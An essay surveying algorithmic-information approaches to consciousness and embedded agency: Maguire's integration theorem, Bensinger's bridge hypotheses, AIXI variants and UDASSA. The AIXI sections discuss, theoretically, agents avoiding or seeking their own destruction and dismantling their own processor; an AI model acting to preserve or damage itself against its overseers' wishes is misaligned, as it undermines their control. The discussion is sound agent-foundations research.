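The proof needs the assumption about memory. If two different mornings can leave a brain in the same state, f isn't one-to-one, and the search for the original stimulus may find the wrong one. The 2016 paper grants that people are forgetful and reproduce text badly, though they remember general ideas well. It answers that forgetting the right things means separating signal from noise, which requires lossless compression. But two stimuli that differ only in the noise will then leave the same state. A defender could apply f to the signal alone. The assumption would then hold for whatever people never forget, but it isn't clear how much that is.

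The argument from retrieval isn't secure either. The 2016 paper cites an experiment by Gräff and others in which a drug weakened old fear memories in mice during the period after recall when the brain stores a memory again. It also cites Ramirez and others, who used light to activate memory cells in mice and made the animals fear a place where they had never been shocked. So recall can leave a memory open to change, at least in mice. Maguire and colleagues reply that the important question is how specific the editing can be, such as whether someone could make you believe that your toothbrush is green instead of blue without affecting anything else you know. That question is fair, but a brain may still lose information even if nobody can edit its memories separately.

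Another problem is that the definition measures the length of the editing instructions but ignores how long they take to carry out. For a 1,000-bit stimulus, the search in the proof may have to go through 2^1000 candidates, a 302-digit number, which no surgeon could do in a lifetime. Ordinary encryption programs are computable, yet they also make it practically impossible to recover the input from the output without the key. The surgeon's difficulty could therefore be real even if the brain were a computer.

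Perfect compression, which Maguire and colleagues use to motivate the definition, doesn't satisfy it. They say that editing a file becomes harder the more one compresses it, and that at the limit every bit depends on all the others. Let f(z) be the shortest program for z, and let z′ be z with one bit flipped. Running f(z′) gives z′, and flipping the bit back gives z. No general method finds f(z) from z alone, but if you also know the program's length, you can run all programs of that length side by side until one prints z. (If several would do, let f choose the one this search finds first.) For the 100-megabyte Wikipedia extract they discuss, specifying the length takes about 30 bits. They estimate that a person could compress the extract to 12 megabytes, or 96 million bits. If the shortest program is anywhere near that size, the edit difficulty is close to zero.

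A lookup table, however, can make edit difficulty high. The electronic nose could store a random million-bit code for each of 10,000 smells in 1.25 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. The code for lavender doesn't help specify the code for lemon, so getting from one to the other takes almost a million bits. Yet this nose still responds to each smell in isolation, as the original did. It fails to count as integrating only because the definition requires infinitely many possible stimuli, and a human life doesn't contain infinitely many either. For any finite set of stimuli, a program can include the whole table, so the constant c may be as large as the table, and the proof then puts no useful limit on edit difficulty.

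These problems concern one definition of integration, which Tononi's theory doesn't depend on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* describes integration in that theory as physical and not merely functional, and gives its mathematical measure as phi. Maguire and colleagues conclude that efforts to quantify integration are misguided, but a defender of phi can answer that the theorem is about a different quantity. Theories that treat the brain as running models also use compression. Ruffini's *An algorithmic information theory of consciousness* (2017) uses the same mathematics and explains self-awareness as part of the better model a system develops when it interacts with the world.

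Maguire and colleagues' account of qualia gives some support to the view that a string can record experience. They argue that if nothing could record a quale, red would seem new every time we saw it. But we recognise red when we see it again, so memory must hold some record of it. They also suggest, though they call this speculative, that qualia are theories a community shares for predicting its members' behaviour, and that scientific language is too weak to express them. They therefore predict that science should be unable to match human intuition about what other people will do.

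Maguire and colleagues had already qualified the theorem's implications in 2014. The woman's brain obeys the laws of physics, so any change in it that loses no information should in theory be reversible. They suggest that the irreversibility is "observer-centric, as opposed to absolute", and that people call a system conscious when they can't break its behaviour down into independent parts. On that reading, a computer could count as conscious for as long as nobody managed to break its behaviour down. The theorem doesn't show whether anyone could, because it assumes they have unlimited time to try.

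## Hypotheses that link a physical world to what is perceived

Porter had allowed that designers could give an AI axioms linking physical states to feelings. Porter's critic Eliezer Yudkowsky held that any reasoner that models a world needs links of this general kind, whether or not it feels anything. Rob Bensinger developed the thoughts Yudkowsky posted on Facebook into *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013) and several further essays. Yudkowsky and Bensinger argued that the links must be hypotheses, which evidence can overturn, not axioms. Their proposal concerns the part of Dai's question about how a modelled world yields one particular string of symbols.

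### Cai and the coloured string

Bensinger imagines an agent called Cai that sees a sequence of colours (cyan, yellow and magenta) and has to predict the next ones:

CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY ????

Cai starts from the assumption that its world is a cellular automaton, a grid of tiles that change at every step according to fixed local rules. The grid is three tiles by three, and each tile is white, black or grey. Cai takes itself to be the black tile in the centre. Nothing acts diagonally, so Cai can sense only the four tiles that share an edge with it, and it guesses that each group of four colours reports on the south, west, north and east tiles in that order. (Bensinger says that Cai "believes" these things as shorthand for how the program weights its predictions.)

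Two hypotheses fit all sixteen colours.

- **Hypothesis A.** Black tiles look cyan, white tiles look yellow, and grey tiles look magenta. Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, except that a white tile with white on one side and grey on the opposite side turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white tile.
- **Hypothesis B.** The colours work as in A, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan, as if it were black. Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, and nothing else ever changes.

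A has the simpler link between world and colours, and B has the simpler laws. Suppose that in a swap every grey tile touching a white one turns white, and every white tile touching a grey one turns grey. Under both hypotheses the centre and the bottom row then stay black, and the top row goes through these states:

| Step | Colours seen | Top row under A | Top row under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CYYM | white, white, white | white, white, white |
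| 2 | CYYY | white, white, grey | white, white, grey |
| 3 | CYCM | white, black, white | white, grey, white |
| 4 | CYYY | white, white, grey | grey, white, grey |
| 5 | A predicts CYCM, B predicts CMCM | white, black, white | white, grey, white |

Hypotheses A and B start to differ at step 3, when Cai sees cyan to the north. Under A, the north tile is black and turns white at the next step. Under B, it is grey, so it passes its shade to both top corners. Cai can't see the corners and notices nothing at step 4. At step 5, the grey in the top left corner reaches the west tile, and the second colour should turn magenta.

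This resembles the two records of the emeralds, where a learner made opposite predictions from the same experiences. But the emerald learner's encoding was fixed before learning began, whereas Cai's uncertainty about how the world looks is part of its hypotheses, and one more group of colours can resolve it.

### How much a bridge may explain

A claim like "northern greys look cyan" is a bridge hypothesis, an uncertain and revisable claim about how states of a modelled world correspond to what an agent perceives. Bensinger shows that complexity can move between the bridge and the physics, but he gives no formula for weighing one against the other. The obvious formula counts every bit equally:

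weight of a hypothesis = 2^(−(bits for the world + bits for the bridge))

If A's extra laws take 25 bits and B's exception in the bridge takes 10, then B starts with 2^15 (about 33,000) times the weight of A. These figures are invented, and a different universal machine could give A the greater weight.

An agent that penalizes complexity in bridge hypotheses too lightly will arrive at absurd physics. In Bensinger's example, the universe consists of a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each of its atoms to some complex experience. If the penalty is too heavy, the agent will insist on the simplest possible bridge, which says that whatever exists is experienced just as it is. It will then conclude that the world is a series of objects shaped like its own mental states.

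Counting bits equally solves the apricot problem, because a bridge that lists experiences atom by atom contains the whole string of experiences. The hypothesis is therefore at least as long as a program that copies the data, and it predicts the future no better. A commenter similarly argued that someone can always invent an encoding under which a rock's atoms spell out a person's experiences so far, but they will have to rewrite it as soon as the person experiences something new.

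Equal counting doesn't always avoid the opposite extreme. For sixteen colours, a short program that predicts colours without a grid may well beat both A and B. The case for a physical world depends on longer and more varied experience, which a few simple laws might compress better than any hypothesis structured like the experience.

### Bridges to the agent's own hardware

Cai can't be a single tile, because a tile with three possible states can't carry out Cai's computations. Either Cai's thinking happens somewhere outside the grid, or the grid is a rough picture of a more complicated world. In the second case, Cai will eventually need hypotheses about which part of the world is doing its thinking. People needed such hypotheses too. Bensinger notes that Aristotle thought the brain was an organ for cooling the blood, and that people had to use microscopes and look inside other people's heads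 to find out about neurons.

Bensinger describes the difficulty as a type error, which occurs when a program tries to compare a number with a word, for example. People describe the universe in terms of atoms or quantum fields, but their sensory data come in a different format, such as red and green. Renaming Cai's black tiles "cyan" wouldn't help, because the cyan of a tile that nobody sees would still differ from the cyan that Cai perceives.

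Even an agent with very good access to its own workings would need some bridge. Suppose an AI could decode its visual field into 0s and 1s, and then saw through a microscope that each of its transistors has either a positive or a negative voltage. It would still have to find out whether a positive voltage goes with a 1 or a 0. This bridge takes only one bit to specify, far less than a person needs to connect neurons with colours. Bridges can also start from non-sensory data. For example, an agent that can tell how much memory it is using learns that the universe contains a computer with at least that much memory.

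Bensinger argues that an agent can't represent all of itself at once, because the representation would have to include itself in full detail, and so on forever. A commenter replied that a program can contain its own source code, using a standard trick called quining. Others answered that source code leaves out the current contents of the machine's memory, which often determine what the program does next.

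This is a reason why a physical agent might find it hard to place its percepts in physics. When someone sees red, neurons made of atoms fire, but the person can't tell this from the red they see. One reader objected that the essay didn't need to bring in the "hard problem" of consciousness, the question of why physical processes come with experience at all. Bensinger answered that the problem is real and difficult, and that it concerns bridge hypotheses. His account explains why a link between neurons and seeing blue would have to be learned separately, but not why seeing blue feels like anything. Cai's bridge hypothesis would have the same form if Cai had no experiences, and Bensinger says he isn't assuming that it has any. So a reasoner can use a bridge hypothesis to identify which brain state goes with pain, but Porter would still ask how the reasoner knows what pain is.

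Designers could try to avoid the subject by building in one fixed bridge rule as an axiom. Bensinger objects that they don't know the right rule with certainty, and that making an AI stubborn doesn't make it well informed. Suppose Cai's designers build in A's colour rule, but northern greys actually look cyan. When CMCM arrives at step 5, Cai has to give up A's laws. It can't consider the exception in the bridge, so it must look for even more complicated physics. The same thing would happen to an agent whose axiom was correct until its hardware changed.

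### Whether an agent can do without bridges

Bensinger himself finds bridge hypotheses awkward. In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014), he worries that if designers draw a permanent line between physical hypotheses and bridges, they may penalise complexity too heavily on one side. A scheme that suits one kind of brain might also fail when the agent extends its visual cortex onto new hardware. Bridges also look suspiciously dualist. If the world is purely physical, an agent that fully understood it should have beliefs that match the world, without an extra clause connecting the world to a mind.

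Bensinger accepts that the agent, Cai, may learn that its percepts are only states of its own circuits. He argues that it would still have to distinguish them from its hypotheses, because they have different uses. Cai needs percepts to update its picture of the world, and hypotheses to predict which colour it will see next. It also needs a bridge between the two, because otherwise the data it collected would never change its beliefs.

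This argument shows that something must connect percepts with hypotheses, but not that the connection must be a separate hypothesis. A commenter under *Building Phenomenological Bridges* had already made this objection. Cai could write each of its hypotheses as one Python program that prints the predicted colours. Any two programs that always print the same colours amount to the same claim about Cai's future, even if only one contains a grid and a colour rule. In the commenter's view, people separate the bridge from the physics only because doing so is efficient for their brains.

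The commenter is right as far as predicting colours goes. Solomonoff induction works this way, encoding the simulated world and the part that reads out the data in a single string of bits. Separating the two matters once an agent cares about something other than its percepts. Suppose Cai's task is to turn as many tiles grey as possible. At step 4, hypotheses A and B disagree about whether a corner that Cai can't see is grey. If a program prints the right colours without representing any tiles, Cai can't use it to count the grey ones.

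Bensinger knew of one framework that might avoid bridges, updateless decision theory (UDT), which Dai proposed in 2009. Jim Babcock, Vladimir Slepnev and Dai had brought it up in reply to the bridge proposal. A UDT agent chooses a rule for turning inputs into outputs and judges the rule by its consequences, rather than revising its beliefs as data arrive. As a commenter explained, the agent has a prior over programs for whole worlds and a description of its own program. It tries to prove statements of the form "if my program turns inputs into outputs like this, the world will go like that". While looking for a proof, it may discover that certain transistors in the simulated world must behave according to its own choice, although nobody told it what a transistor was.

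The commenter admitted that this has a drawback, because the agent's goals must be defined in terms of whatever the world is ultimately made of, and nobody knows how to describe a paperclip in those terms. Bensinger wrote that he didn't understand UDT well enough to say whether it solved the problem. He concluded that if real reasoners benefit from distinguishing their beliefs from the information that changes them, designers shouldn't remove the distinction just because the world is all of one kind.

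### An agent that must predict damage to itself

The goal of this work is naturalized induction. In *Naturalized Induction*, Bensinger (2020) describes this as a way of learning from data in which the reasoner treats itself, its data and its hypotheses as reducible to the physical things it believes in. Solomonoff induction does not do this. In *Bridge Collapse*, Bensinger (2014) calls it Cartesian, after René Descartes, who thought that mind and body could affect each other but that either could exist without the other.

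*Bridge Collapse* begins with TALE-SPIN, a 1976 program that wrote stories by working out how characters would respond to problems. In one story, Henry Ant falls into a river and his friend Bill Bird rescues him. The programmers had represented falling as gravity moving a character, as though gravity were a character too. So gravity also ended up in the river, and it drowned because it couldn't swim and had no friends to rescue it. TALE-SPIN failed to separate physical forces from characters. A Cartesian agent makes the opposite mistake by separating its own thinking from the world so completely that it can't represent the thinking as part of the world.

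Bensinger illustrates how the separation arises with two machines, Alice and Everett, that take turns sending each other one bit. Alice is the agent, and Everett is everything else. At first Alice considers four possibilities, each with probability 1/4: Everett always sends 0, always sends 1, copies her bit, or flips it. If she sends 1 and gets 1 back, the probabilities of "always 1" and "copies" each rise to 1/2. If Alice instead considers every program, with shorter programs weighted more heavily, she becomes a Solomonoff inductor. But her hypotheses are still only about which bits Everett will send, and the single bridge rule, that a 0 sent is a 0 received, is fixed. None of her hypotheses, however long, describes Everett erasing her memory or changing how she reasons.

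A real machine has to predict events such as an anvil falling on it. Bensinger imagines a version of Cai that is a complex pattern of tiles, with a sensor on its left side and a motor on its right. Its goal is to have more grey tiles in the world, and it has a bridge hypothesis linking its percepts to the sensor. Without any special rule about anvils, this Cai can work out that if one hits the sensor, its actions will no longer respond to its surroundings and the world will then contain fewer grey tiles. The designers of a Cartesian robot would have to anticipate each danger and train the robot to avoid whatever it sees just before that danger occurs.

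### Replies on AIXI's behalf

Defenders of AIXI, the Solomonoff-based agent that also acts, answered that it could learn these facts like any others. One commenter under *Building Phenomenological Bridges* imagined AIXI running on a laptop. AIXI finds the laptop, flips a bit inside it, sees blue, and infers that its experiences depend on this machine. It could then work out that smashing the laptop would end its rewards, without any concept of itself. Bensinger replied that AIXI is uncomputable but considers only computable worlds, so a world containing AIXI is never among its hypotheses. This is correct, but AIXI might need only the much weaker hypothesis that something in the laptop determines what it sees.

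Bensinger also argued that even a computable approximation couldn't predict its own destruction, because destruction isn't a string of digits and the theory has no programs that stop. This claim is too strong for the universal prior as usually defined, which gives some weight to programs that stall, so an agent using it can expect its data to end. It is harder to say whether the agent would expect the data to end when the anvil lands.

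Another commenter's defence of AIXI helps to answer this. If S(t) is the state of the world at time t, AIXI will find some function f that locates its own machine in that state and reads off the input, so that its prediction is f(S(t)). The commenter calls f AIXI's own phenomenological bridge and says that it emerges from the formalism without being added. But many functions fit the same past. One might search the simulated world for a working camera and print its reading. After an anvil destroys the machine, that search never finishes, so the program predicts that the data will end. Another might read the electric field at certain positions, which still have a field after the machine is destroyed, so this program predicts more data. The universal prior gives more weight to the shorter program, regardless of which is right about what follows the anvil. AIXI therefore has bridges, but the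 prior gives no assurance that it will favour a sensible one for predicting the destruction of its own machine, which is the case that matters most.

Even an agent that expected its data to end might not avoid that outcome. If AIXI counts an ended future as zero further reward, it will avoid anvils when its rewards are positive and seek them when its rewards are negative. A commenter noted that the choice of numbers easily leads people to imagine characters that aren't in the formalism. With rewards of 0 and 1, they imagine a pleasure-seeker that will protect itself, and with −1 and −0.999, a tortured creature that longs to die.

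In a comment on *Bridge Collapse*, V_V argued that Bensinger had conflated two problems. Any agent that learns by trial and error may do something fatal before learning that it is fatal. Researchers often assume that such agents face an ergodic environment, roughly one where no mistake is permanent, and V_V doubted that anyone would find a general solution without that assumption. But an agent that already has a good model of the world can treat "this destroys me" as "after this I can never gain reward", even if it has no theory of its own mind. V_V added that people start out as intuitive dualists and learn otherwise, and that even those who believe in souls act on the knowledge that drugs and injuries affect thinking.

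Bensinger conceded that if "some crude hack" made the flaws harmless, there would be no need to abandon Solomonoff induction. He doubted that a hack would do so, because an agent should know everything useful about the physical conditions its thinking depends on, and death is only the most dramatic example.

The best argument for his side came from a commenter who looked at how AIXI evaluates actions. AIXI inserts each possible action into a world program from outside and computes what follows. If the world program is detailed enough to include AIXI's own processor, the inserted actions override the processor's output. In the model, the processor uses power, gives off heat and does nothing useful. The commenter compared it to a noisy, useless component in a circuit diagram, which any engineer would remove. Such an agent might carefully protect its motors and its reward circuit while removing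 its own processor. More detailed models make this problem worse, because an agent that modeled the whole computer as a sealed box would leave the box alone.

Someone objected that no program can predict its own output before computing it, so every computable agent must treat part of itself as a black box, and a sensible agent won't tamper with it. The reply was that the agent must first know where that part is and what counts as tampering. That knowledge is a bridge hypothesis about the agent's own computation, so Bensinger's conclusion still holds on this point. However, he doesn't provide a formal method for learning such hypotheses.

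### Stating the problem exactly

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, set out what such a method would have to achieve. Nate Soares, of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), first writes Solomonoff's task as a contest between predictors. An environment M is a program that outputs bits, and a predictor A gives a probability for each bit before seeing it. The score S_M(A) is A's total log loss with a minus sign in front. The overall score is

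SI(A) = Σ 2^(−length(M)) · S_M(A), over all environments M

and Solomonoff induction is the ideal way to get a high one.

Soares can't fill in any piece of this formula for a predictor that is part of its environment. The sum shouldn't include every program, because almost none of them contain A, and nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it means for a program to contain an algorithm. The sum should include the real world, but we may be wrong about physics again, as scientists were when they thought the world was Newtonian. It isn't clear how to score an agent that builds new sensors or makes its surroundings easier to predict. Nobody knows how to weight "possible realities" by simplicity before deciding what they are.

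A further problem arises if an approximation to Solomonoff induction considers only programs that run for at most t steps per turn. The inductor needs more than t steps per turn to run them all, so any world that computes it also needs more than t steps and is excluded. Soares writes that the inductor "would assign zero probability to its own existence". It might still find a simplified world within its limit that predicts well. Soares concludes that agents need a theory of logical uncertainty, meaning probabilities for the results of calculations too long to carry out.

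These puzzles are distinct from the familiar complaint that nobody can run AIXI. According to MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, an answer to them doesn't need to be runnable either. AIXI succeeds by assuming that the true world is among its hypotheses, but an agent inside the world has to solve different problems, not just approximate AIXI's solution. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of such problems, also starts from the requirement that an agent's models fit inside the environment they describe.

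Soares also describes a game that AIXI's formalism can't express. A box holds ten prizes. An agent may take one, or it may crack the box open and take all ten, which requires a very long calculation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. Suppose two agents both output the code that opens the box. The one that calculated the code overheats and gets nothing, while the one that already had it stored gets ten prizes. In AIXI's formalism, the environment responds only to the agent's actions, so no environment can give them different outcomes for the same action. AIXI could learn from experience that trying to crack boxes goes badly, but it couldn't represent the reason, which is that its own computation produces heat.

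Soares points out that goals need a link to the world just as percepts do. Suppose an agent's goal is to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bonded to four others. A program that simulates a universe has no labels marking which of its bits represent carbon atoms, and if the universe runs on quantum mechanics, it may contain nothing that corresponds exactly to the atoms in the definition. Soares calls the task of finding them ontology identification. The UDT agent had the same difficulty with paperclips, and a perfect bridge to the agent's percepts wouldn't remove it.

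### What has since been proved

In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring tried to put an agent inside its environment's computation. In their most extreme model, the agent is just some of the bits on the environment's tape. In the Facebook discussion, Yudkowsky judged that a version with a separate tape for the agent was still basically Cartesian. Joshua Fox disagreed, because the environment could write on that tape like any other and the separation was only a way of explaining the model. Soares objected that the model requires a probability distribution that already contains our beliefs about the environment, so it offers little guidance on how to learn them.

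Ten years after Soares's report, *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) proved some results about a more modest change to AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter too call AIXI a Cartesian dualist and mention the common comparison with a person playing a video game. The simplest repair is to let one universal prior cover both the agent's actions and its percepts. Researchers had usually assumed that this fails, but Wyeth and Hutter found no detailed analysis of it.

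They call the repaired agent joint AIXI. Write h for the history so far, a for the next action and e for the percept that follows. Joint AIXI predicts the percept with the universal prior M for whole histories:

probability of e = M(hae) / M(ha)

Ordinary AIXI treats its actions as inputs that carry no information about which world program is right, whereas joint AIXI gives more weight to the programs that predicted those actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore class joint AIXI's reasoning as a kind of evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about the world.

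Wyeth and Hutter's main negative result concerns nearly the simplest environment possible, in which the agent outputs a bit and gets the same bit back as its reward. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never settles on this rule. The probability it gives to the correct reward keeps dropping below a fixed level less than 1, so the product of these probabilities goes to zero. In ordinary AIXI, the hypothesis "the reward copies the action" has a fixed share of the prior and is always right, so the product can never fall below a fixed positive number. The action sequences on which joint AIXI fails must be uncomputable, because if the actions were computable, the whole history would be too, and M would learn it.

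The remedy is to normalize M so that its probabilities for the next symbol sum to 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalized predictor learns any deterministic environment that their formalism allows and that keeps responding, whatever the agent does. Since normalizing is enough to bring the correct reward's probability to 1, the missing probability in the copying environment must have been on the string stopping, not on the wrong reward. Normalization removes that possibility, which was also the prior's only way to represent an end to the agent's percepts. Joint AIXI can therefore learn what its actions do in these environments, but only by ruling out that its data will ever end.

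Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the positive result extends to environments with randomness, and they have no guarantee that learning is fast. The negative result assumes that an adversary picks the actions, but joint AIXI picks its own and might never produce a sequence that defeats it. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), programs probably can't approximate joint AIXI from below as they can M. The history that joint AIXI produces may then lie outside the class of histories it considers, even in a well-behaved environment.

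Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, which researchers at MIRI published in 2015. Its hypotheses are programs that can consult a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about the outputs of programs that may themselves consult it. This puts the agent and its possible environments on the same level of computability, so the agent can consider worlds that contain agents like itself, which answers Bensinger's objection that AIXI can't. Programs can also approximate a suitable oracle in the limit. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it isn't clear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself. It also wouldn't help with Soares's box, where the whole difficulty is the computation that thinking requires.

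Self-AIXI, another variant, is uncertain about both its own behaviour and its environment. However, it assumes the two are independent, so what it learns about its own behaviour gives it no evidence about the world that runs it. Wyeth and Hutter leave aside more radical departures, including UDT and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism.

Unlike ordinary AIXI, joint AIXI, reflective AIXI and Self-AIXI predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The percepts are still symbols from a fixed list, at fixed places in the history, and any bridge between the physical world and those percepts is still implicit in the programs that predict them. Cai's choice between a simple bridge with complicated laws and a complicated bridge with a simple law still depends on how many bits each takes to describe on the chosen universal machine.

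## Weighing moments of experience by description length

More than a decade before asking the 2012 question, Wei Dai proposed an answer of sorts on a mailing list for people who suspected that every possible universe exists. Dai's idea, from the late 1990s, was to use description length to measure experiences themselves, and not just hypotheses about where data come from. The programmer Hal Finney became the idea's main advocate and summarized it in *UD + ASSA* (2005). The computer scientist Paul Christiano arrived at it independently in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (2011), then added a note saying that Dai had thought of it first. Dai had given up the idea before asking the 2012 question, and commented that it had been "my main approach" until updateless decision theory replaced it.

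The name, now usually written UDASSA, stands for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption".

### A moment drawn at random

The universal distribution is the universal prior applied to a whole string rather than to the beginning of a longer one, so a string's weight is again roughly 2^(−K).

The self-selection assumption connects these weights with experience. Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* divides a conscious life into observer-moments, which are too short to contain any perceptible change. Under this assumption, you reason as if your current moment were drawn at random from all observer-moments, with heavier ones more likely to come up. To turn a moment into a string, Issa Rice's wiki page *UDASSA* suggests scanning the brain and encoding the scan in a standard format. The result is an observer state, which is all the information the observer contains at that moment.

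So UDASSA, like Solomonoff induction, starts after someone has chosen a format. It also weighs every string, whether or not being that string feels like anything. The number 3 has a very short program, so it gets far more weight than any human experience. Finney admitted that his principle seemed to suggest you might be a table or the number 3, and replied that we should compare ourselves only with objects of similar nature and complexity. Rice mentions that a utility function (a rule for ranking outcomes) could instead ignore the number 3. Both approaches need an independent way to tell which strings are experiences, and UDASSA doesn't supply one.

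### The world and the pointer

A program for an observer state could simply contain the state, bit by bit. Finney strongly suspected that most of the weight comes from programs with two parts. The first part generates a universe, and the second, the pointer, finds one observer in it and prints that observer's state:

weight of an experience = Σ 2^(−(bits for the world + bits for the pointer)), over all pairs that print it

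Suppose a 1,000-bit world contains two experiences, one with a 50-bit pointer and the other with a 60-bit pointer. If we ignore all other programs, their weights are 2^(−1,050) and 2^(−1,060). The world's bits cancel in the ratio, so the first experience has 2^10 = 1,024 times the weight of the second. Someone who knew only that they were having one of these experiences should be 99.9% sure it was the first.

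Real pointers could be short. The observable universe has room for about 3 × 10^83 brains, so 277 bits can pick out one brain-sized region, and another 62 can pick out a tenth of a second since the Big Bang. The pointer also needs a rule for reading an experience out of the matter there, and the length of that rule depends on what experience consists of. But if a brain state takes a billion bits to write down, the two-part program is still much shorter than one that contains the state, even with a million-bit rule.

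Including the pointer's length also resolves a worry from *Consciousness based on information or computation?* (1999), a thread that Dai started. A program that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on is very short, and it eventually prints every string, including the one for your present experience. Finney reported that several people had noticed this and that it seemed to make us the likely products of such a program. But a pointer to one particular billion-bit number has to specify that number, which typically takes about a billion bits. The counting program plus its pointer is therefore no shorter than a program that contains the experience outright.

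Finney used description length in a related way in *Computability of consciousness* (1999). With an elaborate enough mapping, one can match events in a sofa to the steps of Einstein's thinking, which can make the sofa's consciousness seem a matter of interpretation. Finney answered that the mapping from Einstein's brain is much simpler, which gives an objective reason to prefer it. Dai, quoted in Finney's *Re: Qualia and the Galactic Loony Bin* (1999), suggested that a theory of qualia could do without a definition of implementation. Under UDASSA, there is no need to decide whether the sofa implements Einstein. Every way of reading Einstein's state out of the sofa adds to the weight of that state, but the additions are negligible. Finney found this promising, though he noted that it brings in multiple universes and makes the material of a computer matter, contrary to most computational theories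 of mind.

The universal prior doesn't guarantee that the shortest program will split into separate parts for the world and the pointer. A pointer might reuse some of the world's code, and then the two lengths can't be measured separately and the world's bits no longer cancel. The split also assumes that the shortest program contains a world. The physicist Markus Müller's *Law without law* (2020) starts from observer states without making that assumption.

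In Rice's reconstruction, Christiano weighed experiences directly because the universe might be infinite. The usual method chooses a universe by simplicity and then counts the observers in it equally, but infinitely many observers can't have equal shares that add up to 1. Pointers avoid this problem because no complete pointer program is the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, the sum of 2^(−length) over such programs is therefore at most 1. However many observers a 1,000-bit world contains, the pointers into it contribute at most 2^(−1,000) in total. As a result, some observers must count for more than others, even if their experiences are identical.

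### What copying does to weight

An exact copy of a person has the same observer state as the original, and every program that prints that state adds to its weight. If the original and the copy each have their own 50-bit pointer into the 1,000-bit world, the total weight is 2^(−1,049), twice what it would be with one person. Finney accepted this and wrote that "copies count". Dai had also thought that two computers independently running the same conscious program should contribute twice as much as one.

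Dai then asked about a second computer that runs nothing and only copies the first one's state after every operation. UDASSA seems to give the copied record full weight if it is as easy to find as the original, because the prior applies to strings regardless of how they were produced. Finney saw that even a sufficiently detailed X-ray of a brain would increase the weight of the moment it recorded. People who think consciousness requires a running process will find this hard to accept.

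Copying doesn't always increase weight, though. Suppose the shortest way to find each copy is to find the pair with 50 bits and then choose between them with one more. Each copy then has a 51-bit pointer, and together they weigh 2^(−1,050), the same as one person.

Rice finds the same ambiguity in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters toss a coin while Beauty sleeps. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. Philosophers disagree about whether she should give heads a probability of 1/3 or 1/2 when she wakes. If all three wakings have equally long pointers, UDASSA gives 1/3. If one bit specifies the coin and tails needs a second bit for the day, heads has weight 1/2 and each tails waking has 1/4, so the answer is 1/2. Rice doesn't know which is right, and UDASSA gives no definite answer until someone works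 out the shortest programs.

Randall (2018), in *Objective and Subjective Solomonoff Probabilities in Quantum Mechanics*, also treats observer states as the outputs of programs but needs no pointer to each copy. In one example, a machine destroys a person and makes three copies, two of whom see a dead cat and one a live cat. A single program generates all three results. If that program is 3 bits long, seeing the dead cat gets a weight of 2 × 2^(−3) = 1/4 and seeing the live cat gets 1/8, which normalise to probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. For Sleeping Beauty, Randall favours a probability of 1/2, arguing that only the coin toss generates new cases and that the amnesia is just a mental mistake.

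In Randall's scheme, a result's weight doesn't depend on where or when it appears in the program's run, so no copy gets extra weight for having an easily described location. To get this, Randall adds a principle of indifference that divides weight equally among the results, and concedes that algorithmic probability alone doesn't cover the case. Equal division fails if there are infinitely many copies, and UDASSA's unequal pointers have the advantage in that case.

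### Predicting what a copy will see

Suppose a robot uses Solomonoff induction to predict its camera feed. An engineer switches it off and duplicates it, including its memory. When the two robots are switched on, one will face a red wall and the other a blue one. Some of the programs that have printed the feed so far will print red next, and others blue. If specifying each camera's location takes the same number of bits, each group has about half the weight. A program that followed both cameras would need two pointers, and would print a mixture that neither robot receives.

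Adding a giant iron arrow beside the robot facing the red wall might shorten its pointer by three bits. Red would then have eight times the weight of blue, or a probability of 8/9. Both robots would make this prediction, because they have the same data until their cameras come on. If each bets $8 on red to win $2, each expects to gain 89 cents, but together they always lose $6. The robot facing blue has a log loss of only about 3.2 bits, but, as with the emeralds, a bound on total error doesn't make 8/9 a sensible probability to bet with.

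Description length also determines what the robot expects to survive, as it did for AIXI and the anvil. Suppose the engineer dismantles the robot and rebuilds it from new parts. If the shortest pointer is tied to the camera's original material, the robot will expect its data to end. The rebuilt robot will reject that pointer when it receives new data, but by then it will have already made the wrong prediction.

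The shortest rule could be even stranger if there were a trillion identical computers with a small black hole beside one of them. It might pick out that machine as "the computer next to the black hole." If someone then moved the black hole, an inductor on the machine would expect its next readings to come from a different computer.

UDASSA doesn't link one moment to the next. In *Copies Count* (2005), Finney imagines a traveller who is teleported to both Washington and Moscow, with one copy waking in each, and gives each city a probability of 1/2. If someone duplicates the Moscow copy an hour later, and all three people are equally easy to find, Washington has a third of the weight. UDASSA gives the weights at both times, but it doesn't determine whether the traveller should expect to be in Washington at the later time with probability 1/2 or 1/3. In the 1999 thread, Dai was willing to accept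 that moments aren't linked, telling Finney that his consciousness "dwells here in Hal Finney, 1999, period", and that its forward flow is an illusion.

### People who are easy to find

Enthusiasts joke that people matter more if they stand beside black holes or have giant arrows pointing at them. Rice is more troubled by the effect of ordinary distance. If pointers measure coordinates from some natural origin, two people on Earth may need pointers of different lengths, and the person whose pointer is k bits shorter gets 2^k times the weight of the other. A person's weight would also change as they walked through a park, though they would feel no more or less real.

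Finney had asked Dai a similar question in 1999. He imagined spending half his days with a big brain, which is easier to find, and half with a small one, and asked whether he should be puzzled on the small-brain days. Dai replied that perhaps he should, but that he should take comfort in not being someone briefly formed out of bouncing air molecules, and remember that you can't directly experience your measure. Dai's answer is consistent, but it leaves very little evidence for the weights. If they don't affect how a moment feels, the only evidence is a single observation of which moment one is in.

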